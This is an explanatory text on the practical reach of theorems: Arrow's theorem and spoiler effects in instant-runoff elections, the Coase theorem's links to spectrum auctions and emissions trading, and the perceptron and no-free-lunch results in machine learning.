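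### Spoilers in ranked-choice elections

In the United States, "ranked-choice voting" usually means instant runoff. If no candidate has a majority of first choices, the candidate with the fewest is eliminated and those ballots go to their next remaining choice. This repeats until a candidate has a majority of the remaining ballots. Like the Borda count, instant runoff violates independence, so a losing candidate can be a spoiler, changing who wins by running.

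In Alaska's special election for the U.S. House of Representatives in August 2022, a losing candidate changed the result. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune 2023) gives the Democrat, Mary Peltola, 75,799 first choices, and the Republicans Sarah Palin and Nick Begich 58,974 and 53,810. Begich was eliminated, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,277 to 86,044. But 34,078 of Palin's voters had ranked Begich second, and if Palin had not stood, he would have beaten Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458. Begich would also have won if 5,400 of those Palin voters had stayed at home, because Palin would then have been eliminated first.

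Graham-Squire and McCune found a spoiler effect in three of 182 American elections, or 1.6%. Their sample leaves out elections won in the first round, of which there were at least 100, so the overall rate is lower. Much more often, in 95 of the 182, the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast, because many voters had ranked neither finalist. Graham-Squire and McCune suggest that advocates who promise majority winners should adjust their rhetoric.

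### "No system is perfect"

Arrow's theorem applies to plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most first choices wins, and it doesn't rank imperfect voting systems. It therefore doesn't support the argument, sometimes made against voting reform, that there is no point in changing the current system because no system is perfect. To compare systems, we have to decide which failures matter and measure how often each system produces them.

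When researchers do this, plurality tends to perform poorly. Kurrild-Klitgaard reports a study by Nicholas Miller, who simulated elections from English survey data for 1992 to 2010. Plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about a quarter of cases, while instant runoff elected that candidate in nearly all of them. One could reject the Condorcet winner as the standard, perhaps because such a candidate can be everybody's second choice and few people's first. Arrow's theorem doesn't resolve that disagreement about what elections are for.

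Some reformers make the opposite claim, that voters should rate candidates instead of ranking them because ratings escape the theorem. This is true if each voter's ratings stay fixed whoever else is standing, since each candidate's total then depends only on that candidate's own ratings. But many voters will give their favourite the top score and the worst candidate zero. Suppose five voters prefer A to B and four prefer B to A. With only these two standing, A wins by 50 points to 40 on a scale from 0 to 10. Then C, whom A's supporters detest, enters the race. They now give A 10, B 8 and C 0, while B's supporters give B 10, C 5 and A 0. B wins with 80 points to A's 50 and C's 20, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A's supporters could have prevented this by giving B zero, the sort of exaggeration that Gibbard's theorem leads us to expect. Rating may still be a good system,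 but its advocates need evidence about how people fill in the ballots.

### Effects on election law

Arrow's theorem clearly affected how researchers evaluate voting systems, but its effect on which systems governments adopt is much harder to show. Australia introduced instant runoff for its federal House of Representatives in 1918, 33 years before Arrow's book, so the theorem can't explain where the method came from. American reformers' choice of instant runoff doesn't show that they were following social choice theory either, because instant runoff can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, while several other methods always elect one when there is one. Riker's argument still circulates, for example in the Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, but that doesn't show that it has changed any law.

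Burlington, Vermont, looks like the best candidate for a direct effect of the theorem. In 2009 its instant runoff elected Bob Kiss as mayor, although Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner, and the city later repealed the system. Critics could describe the result in terms of social choice theory, but Kurt Wright's supporters had reason to object without any theorem, because he would have won under plurality.

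## The Coase theorem, radio licences and pollution permits, 1959 to the present

In the 1950s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave away radio and television licences after hearings at which applicants argued that they would serve the public best. In 1959 the British economist Ronald Coase argued in an article that the FCC should consider letting people buy and sell frequencies instead. The usual objection was that stations would interfere with each other's signals. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) explains Coase's answer that the government limits interference by restricting what licence holders may do, and that frequency owners could limit it through prices. If one station would gain more from interfering with another than the other would lose, it could pay for permission. Some interference would remain, but Coase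 thought the aim should be to get the most value from the spectrum rather than to minimise interference, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023). When he presented his ideas to the FCC, the first question was "Tell us, Professor, is this all a big joke?", according to Reason's *Ronald Coase vs. the Broadcast Monopolists*.

Economists at the University of Chicago thought Coase had made a mistake. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) recounts that Aaron Director, the editor of the journal to which Coase had sent the article, asked him to remove the passage on interference. Director objected that businesses that don't pay for the harm they do will do too much of it. Coase refused, and defended the passage one evening at Director's house in front of Milton Friedman, George Stigler and more than a dozen others. Stigler later said that the vote went from twenty to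 one against Coase to twenty-one to none in his favour. Nobody actually voted, but Coase agreed that the story conveyed what the evening was like. Director then asked him for a longer and more general version, which became "The Problem of Social Cost".

### A factory, its neighbours and a filter

Suppose smoke from a factory does 100 of damage a year to its neighbours, and a filter that would stop the smoke costs 60 a year. If the factory is liable for the damage, it will fit the filter, because 60 is less than 100. If it isn't liable, the neighbours can pay it to fit the filter. They would pay up to 100 and the factory would accept anything above 60, so a price of 80 leaves both better off. The factory fits the filter under either rule, but the law determines who pays for it. If the factory is liable, it pays the 60 itself, and if it isn't, the neighbours pay 80 and the factory keeps 20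 after paying for the filter.

This assumes that bargaining costs nothing. In practice somebody has to find all the neighbours, collect their money, write a contract and check that the factory keeps the filter running. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. The filter makes the two sides 40 better off between them, so if the factory isn't liable and a deal costs more than 40 to arrange, the deal can't benefit both sides and the smoke continues. A liable factory would still fit the filter, since it doesn't need the neighbours' agreement.

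Most economists of the time, following Arthur Pigou, would have made the factory liable, taxed its smoke or moved it elsewhere. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory, and argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Suppose the smoke only dirties washing, which the neighbours could dry indoors for 30. A tax equal to the damage would still lead the factory to spend 60 on the filter. If bargaining cost nothing, a liable factory could instead pay the neighbours 45 to dry their washing indoors, and both would gain.

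Coase gave the example of a rancher whose cattle trample a farmer's crops. A third steer destroys another $3 worth of crops a year. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't, keeping it means turning down the $3 the farmer would pay him to get rid of it. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, so he keeps it only if it is worth more than $3 to him. Sometimes it is best to stop farming the land. If a crop sells for $12 and costs $10 to grow, and the cattle destroy $3 worth of it, a liable rancher would pay up to $3 for the land to lie idle, and the farmer would accept anything above $2.

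### How the argument became a theorem

Coase didn't call this a theorem, and he wrote no equations. Stigler named it the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook, where he stated it as "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal". According to Medema, there are now dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another, and no generally accepted formal proof.

Coase had claimed that costless bargaining leads to the most valuable use of resources (the efficiency claim) and that this use is the same whichever side has the legal right (the invariance claim). The invariance claim needs stronger assumptions. Suppose the factory's neighbours are poor and could pay at most 50 for clean air, but would demand 100 to give it up if they had a right to it. If a filter costs 60, a liable factory fits it and a factory without liability doesn't. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's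 usual sense, because no further deal would be acceptable to both sides, but the legal right determines which one occurs.

Medema considers one version of the theorem valid. If people are rational and transaction costs are zero, they will use resources efficiently whoever starts with the rights. The result will also be the same whoever starts with the rights only if people's preferences are such that changes in wealth don't change the efficient outcome, and if what people can afford doesn't limit how much they can say something is worth to them.

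The dispute over whether the theorem is true has mostly been about what "transaction costs" means. If the term covers only the trouble of meeting and writing contracts, the theorem is false, because people who know different things can fail to agree even without those costs. If it also covers every cost of acquiring information, the theorem is true, but critics complain that it then amounts to little more than the statement that people will reach the best deal when nothing stops them. Medema adopts the broad definition and replies that every provable theorem is a tautology in this sense. He thinks the theorem is a useful benchmark because it leads us to look for whatever is preventing a deal. But he concludes that no real policy problem meets its assumptions, so the claim that it applies to such a problem is always false if taken strictly.

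Coase complained that readers had mistaken the starting point of his argument for its conclusion. Costless bargaining takes up 14 of the paper's 44 pages. Coase then calls it "a very unrealistic assumption" and spends most of the rest comparing markets, firms and governments, all of which are costly to use. He believed that economists overestimated the benefits of regulation, but he thought it could well help with smoke, which usually affects so many people that bargaining would be expensive. In 1988 he wrote that the world without transaction costs, which people had called "Coasian", was really the world of modern economic theory, and that he had hoped to persuade economists to leave it.

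Some readers took the theorem as a case against regulation. Economists who worked in the 1970s told Medema that people had said in department corridors that it made the Clean Air Act unnecessary. Others disliked this conclusion so much that they tried to disprove the theorem, when they only needed to point out that millions of people can't bargain with every power station upwind. Both groups seem to have assumed that the theorem, if valid, must apply to air pollution.

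### Bargaining with private information

In the smoke example, everybody knows that the damage is 100 and the filter costs 60. In practice, a factory usually knows more than its neighbours about the cost of filters, and the neighbours know more about how much the smoke bothers them. To get a better price, the factory might insist that the filter costs 90, and the neighbours might insist that the smoke does only 50 in damage. If neither side gives way, there is no deal.

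Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure completely solves this problem. The theorem covers a seller with one indivisible object and one possible buyer. Each knows their own value for the object and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a range in which every value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so a sale may or may not be worthwhile. Both parties are risk-neutral, and their wealth doesn't affect how much they value the object. Under these assumptions, if participation is voluntary and no outsider contributes money, no procedure leads self-interested people to trade in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

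One way to give both sides a reason to report their values honestly is to charge the buyer the value that the seller reports and give the seller the value that the buyer reports. As in the Vickrey auction, neither can then improve their own price by lying. But if the object is worth 50 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the buyer pays 50 and the seller receives 70, so someone else has to supply the missing 20. The theorem shows that no other procedure can eliminate the shortfall and still make every worthwhile trade happen. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the smallest subsidy that achieves this averages about 17, which equals the average gain from the trades.

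Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in this example produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that a simple game achieves this. The two sides name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 50 asks for about 58 and a buyer with a value of 70 offers 55, so they don't trade, even though a sale would make them 20 better off together. In this game, 44% of worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the trades with the least to gain, so the two sides still get 84% of the total possible gains. A regulator dealing with a harm worth billions might still care about the other 16%.

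How much people lose depends on the case. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that people with private information can still get at least half of the gains from trade if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. In some cases they lose nothing. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. The smoke example would be similar if everyone knew that the filter cost at most 70 and the damage was at least 90.

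Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that wealth doesn't affect what people will pay. They find that efficient trade becomes possible if people are risk-averse enough or if wealth affects their choices strongly enough, and that realistic levels of risk aversion can be sufficient. This slightly complicates the case for the Coase theorem, because the wealth effects that can support its efficiency claim here are also a standard reason to doubt its invariance claim.

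Private information also makes the amount of pollution depend on who holds the legal right. Richard McKelvey, who proved the chaos theorem about voting, and Talbot Page extended the Myerson–Satterthwaite result to bargaining over harms. According to Medema, they found that the outcome favours whoever holds the right, with too much pollution if the polluters hold it and too little if the victims do.

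### Bargains among three parties

A different problem appears with more than two parties, even when they know everything about one another. In 1981 Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen considered two factories, A and B, that pollute a third firm, C. In the numbers Medema gives, the three can earn $40,000 together if A and B shut down. A and B can earn $15,000 without C, A and C can earn $31,000 without B, and B and C can earn $36,000 without A. A deal lasts only if no pair could do better by leaving it, so each pair's shares must add up to at least what that pair could earn. These three minimums add up to $82,000. That total counts each firm's share twice, so the three shares must come to at least $41,000, but there is only $40,000 to divide. Whatever the deal, some pair can therefore do better by making a different one, much as every option in a Condorcet cycle loses to some other option.

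This happens when A and B have the right to pollute. If C has a right to clean air, the efficient deal is stable, so the law matters even though bargaining is free. Coase replied that the firms would eventually see that repeated renegotiation was costing them money, or would sign contracts with penalties for leaving. The example also requires A and B to gain by merging, and critics pointed out that such firms would already have merged if merging were free. One later paper found that such bargains succeed five times in six if all payoffs are equally likely, but this provides little evidence about actual firms, whose payoffs depend on their technology and customers.

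### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people behave as a theorem assumes, though they can't refute the theorem itself. In 1982 Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer gave pairs of students a list of numbers, showing how much each student would earn if a given number was chosen. A coin toss made one student the "controller", who could choose a number without the other's consent. The other student could offer the controller part of their earnings for a different choice. In one version the controller could take $12 and leave the other student with nothing, while another number gave the pair $14 in total.

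In the experiments that Hoffman and Spitzer published in 1982 and 1986, the students chose the number with the largest total payoff in about 95% of bargains when everyone knew all the payoffs, according to Medema. Groups of more than three dozen did about as well as pairs. Hoffman, Spitzer and Don Coursey published a study in 1987 in which the loser had to hold a safe but foul-tasting liquid in their mouth for 20 seconds, and bargainers reached the efficient outcome in 38 of 40 trials.

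Oddly, many controllers split the $14 equally and took $7, though they could have had $12 without any agreement. Perhaps they didn't think winning a coin toss justified taking more. Equal splits largely disappeared when experimenters made students earn the controller's position or explained what it entitled them to.

Hoffman and Spitzer concluded that judges should assume that as many as 38 parties to a dispute can bargain to an efficient result. Their evidence was too weak to support this, because the students in their experiments were already in the same room, could see a table of everyone's payoffs, and had no history of quarrelling. When later experimenters kept payoffs private or made contracts hard to enforce, the results were mixed, and bargainers failed more often to reach the efficient outcome.

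Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler tested the invariance claim more directly in 1990. They first had students trade tokens that the experimenters would buy back for a different amount from each student. Trading matched the theory's prediction almost exactly, which suggests that the students understood the market. The researchers then gave coffee mugs, which cost $6 in the campus shop, to 22 of 44 students at Cornell University. Because they gave out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half should have changed hands, or 11 trades in each round. The four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted about $5.25 to sell a mug, and the median student without one would pay only $2.25 to $2.75.

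The researchers called this the endowment effect: people value something more because they own it. If neighbours feel this way about clean air, whether they get it will depend on whether they already had a right to it. Other economists have blamed part of the gap on students' confusion about the experiment. But a later review of many such studies, which Medema summarises, found that the gap is real, is larger for environmental and health goods than for ordinary private ones, and tends to shrink with experience. The invariance claim is therefore more believable for professional traders than for people living next to a factory, who may negotiate over smoke only once.

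### Neighbours after a lawsuit

Coase's examples included real nuisance cases, and his argument implies that the loser in such a case will buy the right from the winner if the loser values it more. In 1999 the law professor Ward Farnsworth looked for such bargains in 20 nuisance cases that resembled Coase's, where bargaining seemed easy and the judge had given one side the right. He asked the lawyers what happened next. Medema reports that nobody had tried to bargain in any of the cases. The lawyers didn't think the parties would have bargained if the other side had won, either. They said that the parties disliked each other too much and weren't willing to exchange such rights for cash.

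The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner replied that the courts may have given the rights to whoever valued them most, which would leave nothing to bargain over. This may explain some of the cases, but it doesn't fit well with what the lawyers said about their clients. A more serious limitation is that people who fight a lawsuit to judgment have already failed to settle, so they are probably much worse at bargaining than most neighbours.

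Robert Ellickson studied disputes over straying cattle in Shasta County, California, in the early 1980s. The legal rules often made no difference to the outcome, as Coase's argument predicts. But the ranchers and farmers mostly ignored the law and followed a local custom that people are responsible for their own animals, rather than bargaining over legal rights. Over a longer period, the law did matter in California. When the state made ranchers liable for damage by their cattle in the nineteenth century, crop output increased significantly.

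### Spectrum auctions

The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994, 35 years after Coase's article, and sold ten nationwide paging licences for $617 million. Coase deserves some of the credit because he explained how a market in frequencies would deal with interference. Leo Herzel, a law student, had already suggested selling frequencies in 1951, but without that explanation.

It is harder to credit the theorem for spectrum auctions. If bargaining cost nothing and licences could be resold, the firms that valued them most would end up with them however the FCC gave them out. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer an auction to a hearing or a lottery. The efficiency argument for an auction depends on resale being slow or costly, which was Coase's wider point.

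The FCC had tried allocating licences by lottery. In 1989 a little-known partnership won the right to run a mobile phone service on Cape Cod, and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. Licences did move towards the big telephone companies, as the Coase theorem would lead us to expect, but it took years of deals to assemble them into national networks. People used the theorem to support the mistaken view that auction design doesn't matter because resale will correct any errors. Paul Milgrom, who helped to design the 1994 auction, later answered this view with the history of the lotteries and the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that we can't rely on private bargaining to fix a bad allocation.

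Auction theory had the clearest effect on what the FCC did. Milgrom and Robert Wilson, and separately Preston McAfee, proposed selling all the licences at the same time over many rounds, with bidding open on every licence until nobody raised a bid on any of them. This helps bidders who want licences for neighbouring areas, because they can see all the prices during the auction and switch if one licence becomes too expensive. A simpler design had worked badly in New Zealand in 1990. The government used Vickrey's second-price rule but set no minimum price, and one firm that had bid NZ$100,000 paid NZ$6.

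The auctions also raised money, which may well have persuaded more legislators than any argument about efficiency. Congress authorised them in a budget act in 1993, when it was looking for revenue. The FCC's authority to hold them lapsed in March 2023, and Congress restored it in another budget law in July 2025.

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC also used an auction to move frequencies from television to mobile phones. Phone companies valued the frequencies more than many stations did, but they needed the same channels across large areas, and any station could have held out for a huge payment. FCC rules also prevented stations from selling their channels for a different use. The agency therefore bought rights from broadcasters for about $10 billion, moved the remaining stations to other channels, and sold the cleared frequencies for almost $20 billion. This fits Coase's approach of comparing institutions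 well, since the FCC used a central mechanism because of the obstacles to private deals.

### Sulphur dioxide trading

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Congress set a limit on power stations' total emissions that would eventually fall to 8.95 million tons a year, about half their 1980 level. The Environmental Protection Agency gave most of the permits, called allowances, to existing power stations for free. Each allowed its holder to emit one ton, and companies could sell allowances or save them for later years. The program applied to the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to nearly all plants from 2000.

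Suppose two power stations emit 10 tons each, and the government issues only 10 allowances. The first can reduce its emissions for $100 a ton and the second for $300. If each gets five allowances and can't trade, the reductions cost $2,000 in total. If they can trade, the first cuts all 10 of its tons and sells its five allowances to the second, at a price between $100 and $300, and the total cost falls to $1,000. The same reductions happen if the first station starts with all 10 allowances or with none, and only the payments between the two stations change.

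This looks like the invariance claim, but in the sulphur dioxide programme Congress set the limit on pollution. Bargaining only settled which power stations would make the reductions, and the people who breathed the pollution had no part in it. In Coase's example, the polluter and the victims bargain over how much pollution there will be. Emissions trading therefore differs from Coase's case, though people often describe it as an application of the Coase theorem. The theorem would also be a poor argument for the limit, since with costless bargaining nobody would need one.

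The design came more directly from other economists. Thomas Crocker proposed tradable rights for air pollution in 1966, and John Dales proposed them for water in 1968. Dales wanted the government to fix the total amount of waste and let polluters trade rights to it, which is essentially what Congress did in 1990. In 1972 David Montgomery proved that a competitive market in permits achieves a given limit at the lowest cost, no matter who receives the permits initially. Coase's wider argument about property rights may have influenced this work, and he later published an article by Crocker in the journal he edited. But Medema searched the literature of the 1970s and found nobody suggesting the theorem as a remedy for large-scale environmental problems, an association that came later. Regulators also had practical experience by 1990, because the agency had let companies trade some emission reductions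 since the 1970s and had used trading to phase out leaded petrol in the 1980s.

The invariance result was probably most useful in passing the law. Congress could win votes by giving extra allowances to states with many coal-burning plants. As long as the total number of allowances stayed the same, this wouldn't increase pollution or, in theory, the overall cost of reducing it. In 2011, Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins examined eight actual or proposed trading programmes and found modest support for the idea that the initial allocation doesn't affect the outcome.

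Allowances were also much weaker than the property rights Coase had in mind. Under the 1990 law, an allowance "does not constitute a property right", so the government could tighten the limit without compensating anyone. Later rules and court decisions restricted trading between states to protect people downwind, and the price of an allowance fell from more than $1,000 in late 2005 to less than a dollar in 2012.

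Emissions had fallen below the final limit by 2007, so the programme met its target. Trading's contribution is less clear, partly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper in the Midwest. Ron Chan and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the programme saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emissions standard, less than many economists had expected. They also found that trading moved emissions from western plants to eastern ones with more people living downwind. An allowance covered a ton of sulphur dioxide anywhere in the country, so power companies had no reason to consider the added harm to health. Chan and colleagues estimated that this damage was more than $2 billion higher in 2002 than if each plant had kept to its own allowances.

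## Limits on learning machines: perceptrons in 1969 and no free lunch in the 1990s

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a simple kind of neural network can't recognise certain patterns. Many people later blamed their book, *Perceptrons*, for stopping most work on neural networks until the 1980s. The "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s imply that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. People have used these theorems to argue against Darwinian evolution and the possibility of superhuman AI.

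### Rosenblatt's perceptron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, which had a "retina" of 400 sensors connected to 512 association units, each receiving signals from at most 40 sensors. The association units fed eight output units, each of which multiplied every incoming signal by a weight, added up the results, and fired if the total exceeded a threshold. The machine learned by changing these weights whenever it gave a wrong answer. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights performs a task, this procedure will find one after a finite number of corrections.

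For some tasks no such weights exist. Suppose two inputs, each 0 or 1, go straight to an output unit. With both weights at 1 and a threshold of 1.5, the unit fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". But it can't compute exclusive-or, which requires it to fire when exactly one input is 1. It must not fire when both inputs are 0, so the threshold can't be negative. It must fire when either input alone is 1, so each weight must exceed the threshold. The sum of the weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are 1.

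A "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5. It therefore fires when one input is active, for a total of 1, but not when both are, for a total of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

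### The parity theorem

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the task of telling whether the number of active points on the retina is odd. Minsky and Papert thought perceptrons were interesting for combining many small pieces of local evidence, so they limited how many points each association unit could be connected to. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one unit is connected to all the points. Each association unit in the Mark 1 was connected to at most 40 of the machine's 400 points, so no amount of training could have taught it parity.

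To see why, suppose that a perceptron computes parity on n points and that each of its units takes input from at most k of them. Rearranging the points doesn't change how many are active, so we can average the perceptron's totals over all rearrangements and get a new total that also gives the right answer but depends only on the number of active points. This new total is a polynomial of degree at most k in that number. It has to be below the threshold when no points are active, above it for one, below it for two, and so on up to n, so it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can do this at most k times, so k must be at least n. For exclusive-or, with units that each take one input, the polynomial is a straight line, which can't rise above the threshold and come back down.

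The theorem depends heavily on the limit on each unit's input. Suppose instead that 400 hidden units each receive input from the whole retina. The first fires if at least one point is active, the second if at least two are, and so on. If their weights alternate between +1 and −1, the weighted sum is 1 when the number of active points is odd and 0 when it is even.

Minsky and Papert proved a similar result about connectedness, the task of telling whether the active points form a single figure. On a retina of 100 by 100 points, some units would need to look at many hundreds of points. An ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots either. His reply is a good defence of perceptrons as models of human vision, but less helpful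 to an engineer. Rosenblatt had written in 1962 that separating a figure from its background was one of the two most baffling problems he faced.

### Whether the book stopped the research

In the popular account, Minsky and Papert proved that neural networks couldn't work, and researchers gave up. Papert thought the standard history was partly shaped by fairy tales. His essay *One AI or Many?*, on The Daily Papert, retells it as a story about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial.

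The dates don't fit the popular version very well. In 1961, a review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks and pointed out that extra layers would remove them. But nobody had a general rule for training those layers, because when a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, it isn't obvious which units caused the error. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on this for years. "I couldn't imagine anything to do it", Widrow told Olazaran, and by the mid-1960s he was moving to adaptive antennas and signal processing, where his methods worked better. Another group, at the Stanford Research Institute, lost the funding for its neural network in 1966 and turned to robotics. Two of the three main groups had left the field before the book came out.

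Olazaran calls the book the "last push". It may have had more influence than its publication date suggests, because many of its arguments were already well known by the mid-1960s. But Widrow's account is enough to explain why he left, and he considered the book's proofs "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated networks he had been studying.

The book's theorems cover only networks with one layer of adjustable weights and a limit on the inputs each unit receives, so anyone who took the book as a proof that neural networks were hopeless was overreading it. On networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem. They were less careful in a 1971 report meant for funding agencies, where they said they believed that one kind of network with a hidden layer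 could do little more than a perceptron whose units each receive input from only a few points.

Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official interpretation of the debate resulted from the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach of programming machines with explicit rules. Once its supporters controlled the field's resources, their reading of the book became the accepted one. This helps explain why people remembered an intuition as a theorem. But Olazaran also denies that the critics' case was in any way intrinsically superior, which seems to go too far. Widrow had tried hard to train networks with several layers and failed, which was a good reason to doubt such networks whoever controlled the money.

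Back-propagation became the standard solution in the 1980s. It replaces each unit's sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the network's error. The algorithm calculates these effects layer by layer, starting from the output, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. In 1986 David Rumelhart and his colleagues reported that this overcame the problems in the book, and wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines "was misplaced".

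Back-propagation has no general guarantee like the one Rosenblatt had for single-layer networks, since it can settle on weights that are far from the best. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted, partly for this reason, that training of this kind would fail on large problems. Their parity theorem from 1969 still holds, but this prediction was wrong. Developers now use back-propagation to train language models with many billions of weights.

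### Eight ways to label three messages

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every possible learning method, so adding layers doesn't get around them. Suppose three messages, A, B and C, are each either spam or not, which gives eight possible labellings. A spam filter learns the correct labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One filter guesses that C has the same label as B, and another guesses the opposite.

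| Correct labels of A, B, C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|
| S, S, S | right | wrong |
| S, S, N | wrong | right |
| S, N, S | wrong | right |
| S, N, N | right | wrong |
| N, S, S | right | wrong |
| N, S, N | wrong | right |
| N, N, S | wrong | right |
| N, N, N | right | wrong |

Each filter is right about C in four of the eight cases, and so is any other filter. Whatever the labels of A and B, C can still have either label, so any guess is right in exactly one of the two remaining cases.

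In 1996 the computer scientist David Wolpert published a general version of this result. Suppose there is a finite number of possible inputs, each with one of two labels, and we score a learning method only on inputs not in its training data. If we weight all possible labellings equally, every method gets half of these inputs wrong on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that the theorem still holds when the labels are partly random. The theorem also applies to ways of choosing a method. Researchers often use cross-validation, which means holding back some of the data, testing several methods on it, and picking the one that does best. Averaged over all labellings in the same way, picking the one that does worst is just as good.

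Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about optimisation in 1997. It covers algorithms that search for a function's highest value by checking one point at a time, without checking any point twice. If there are finitely many points and possible values, all such algorithms do equally well after the same number of checks, averaged over all possible functions. Suppose there are three points, each with a value of 0 or 1, so that there are eight possible functions. Whichever two points an algorithm checks, it finds at least one 1 in six of the eight functions. On this average, an algorithm that moves towards higher values therefore does no better than one that moves towards lower values.

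### Inductive bias

Spam filters do work, and the theorem helps explain what they need. Suppose A, B and C come from the same sender, so they are probably all spam or all genuine. If each of these two labellings has a 30% chance and the other six share the remaining 40% equally, "same as B" is now right 73% of the time and "opposite of B" 27%.

A learning method's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others. The first filter is biased towards labels that agree, and it succeeds because the messages' labels tend to agree. To get the 73%, we multiply the chance of each labelling by the filter's score on it and add the results. Wolpert's later paper *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses the performance of any such method through a similar sum, an inner product of two lists of numbers with an entry for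 every possible labelling. Performance therefore depends on how well the method matches the problems. A claim that one method is better than another is incomplete until somebody specifies which problems it covers.

This is the most useful lesson of the theorems, but researchers knew much of it already. David Hume had asked in the eighteenth century what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past, and Tom Mitchell had argued in 1980 that learning programs need a bias to generalise. Wolpert's theorem made the point more precise and influenced how people justified their designs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites several works that use the theorems to argue for building a special method for each kind of problem.

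### "All learning algorithms are equivalent"

The theorems are consistent with some methods working better than others in practice. Grigoryan's course notes, *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (2026), still list a common misreading in which students confuse the claim that no algorithm is best everywhere with the claim that there is no better algorithm for their own problem. Wolpert had warned in 1996 that he was not claiming that all algorithms are equivalent in the real world.

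But Wolpert also made the more ambitious claim that nobody has a formal justification for preferring one algorithm to another. If critics objected that real problems aren't spread evenly over all the possibilities, he replied that they would have to show that the true distribution favours their own algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Giving every labelling the same weight assumes that the next label is a coin toss whatever we have seen, which means that learning is impossible. This assumption isn't neutral, so Wolpert has to justify it as much as his critics have to justify theirs.

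They argue that without the assumption, the theorems support a weaker, worst-case conclusion. Every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user chooses. Suppose the model for the spam filter has only two rules, "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam". One method picks the rule that makes fewer mistakes on the training messages. If those messages are a large enough random sample from a source, this method will almost certainly do about as well as the better rule on further messages from that source, whatever the source is like. A method that picks the rule with more mistakes has no such guarantee. We can therefore justify preferring the first method without assuming anything general about the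 world.

This seems right, and it explains why a mathematical theory of learning is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. But the guarantee is relative to the model. If half the messages are spam, both rules are wrong half the time, and the method does no better. Someone still has to choose a model that suits the problem, and the theory is little help with that choice.

### Dembski's argument against evolution

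William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, named a book after the theorems in 2002. He treated evolution as a search for genomes with high fitness. He argued that since no search beats blind chance on average, evolution couldn't have produced complex organisms unless something had adapted the search to its target in advance. Perakh (2003), in *The No Free Lunch Theorems and Their Applications to Evolutionary Algorithms*, reports that the biologist H. Allen Orr considered this use of the theorems the most serious flaw in Dembski's position.

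Wolpert was equally unimpressed, calling Dembski's arguments "fatally informal and imprecise" and "written in jello", according to The Panda's Thumb's *Icons of ID* (2004), a post on a blog about evolution. The Panda's Thumb's *Criticisms of Dembski's No Free Lunch go unnoticed . . . again and again* (2011) summarises the objection that Orr and Wolpert shared. The theorem is about a search over a fixed function, but in evolution the function can change. A gazelle's fitness, for example, depends partly on how fast the cheetahs are, and the cheetahs are evolving too.

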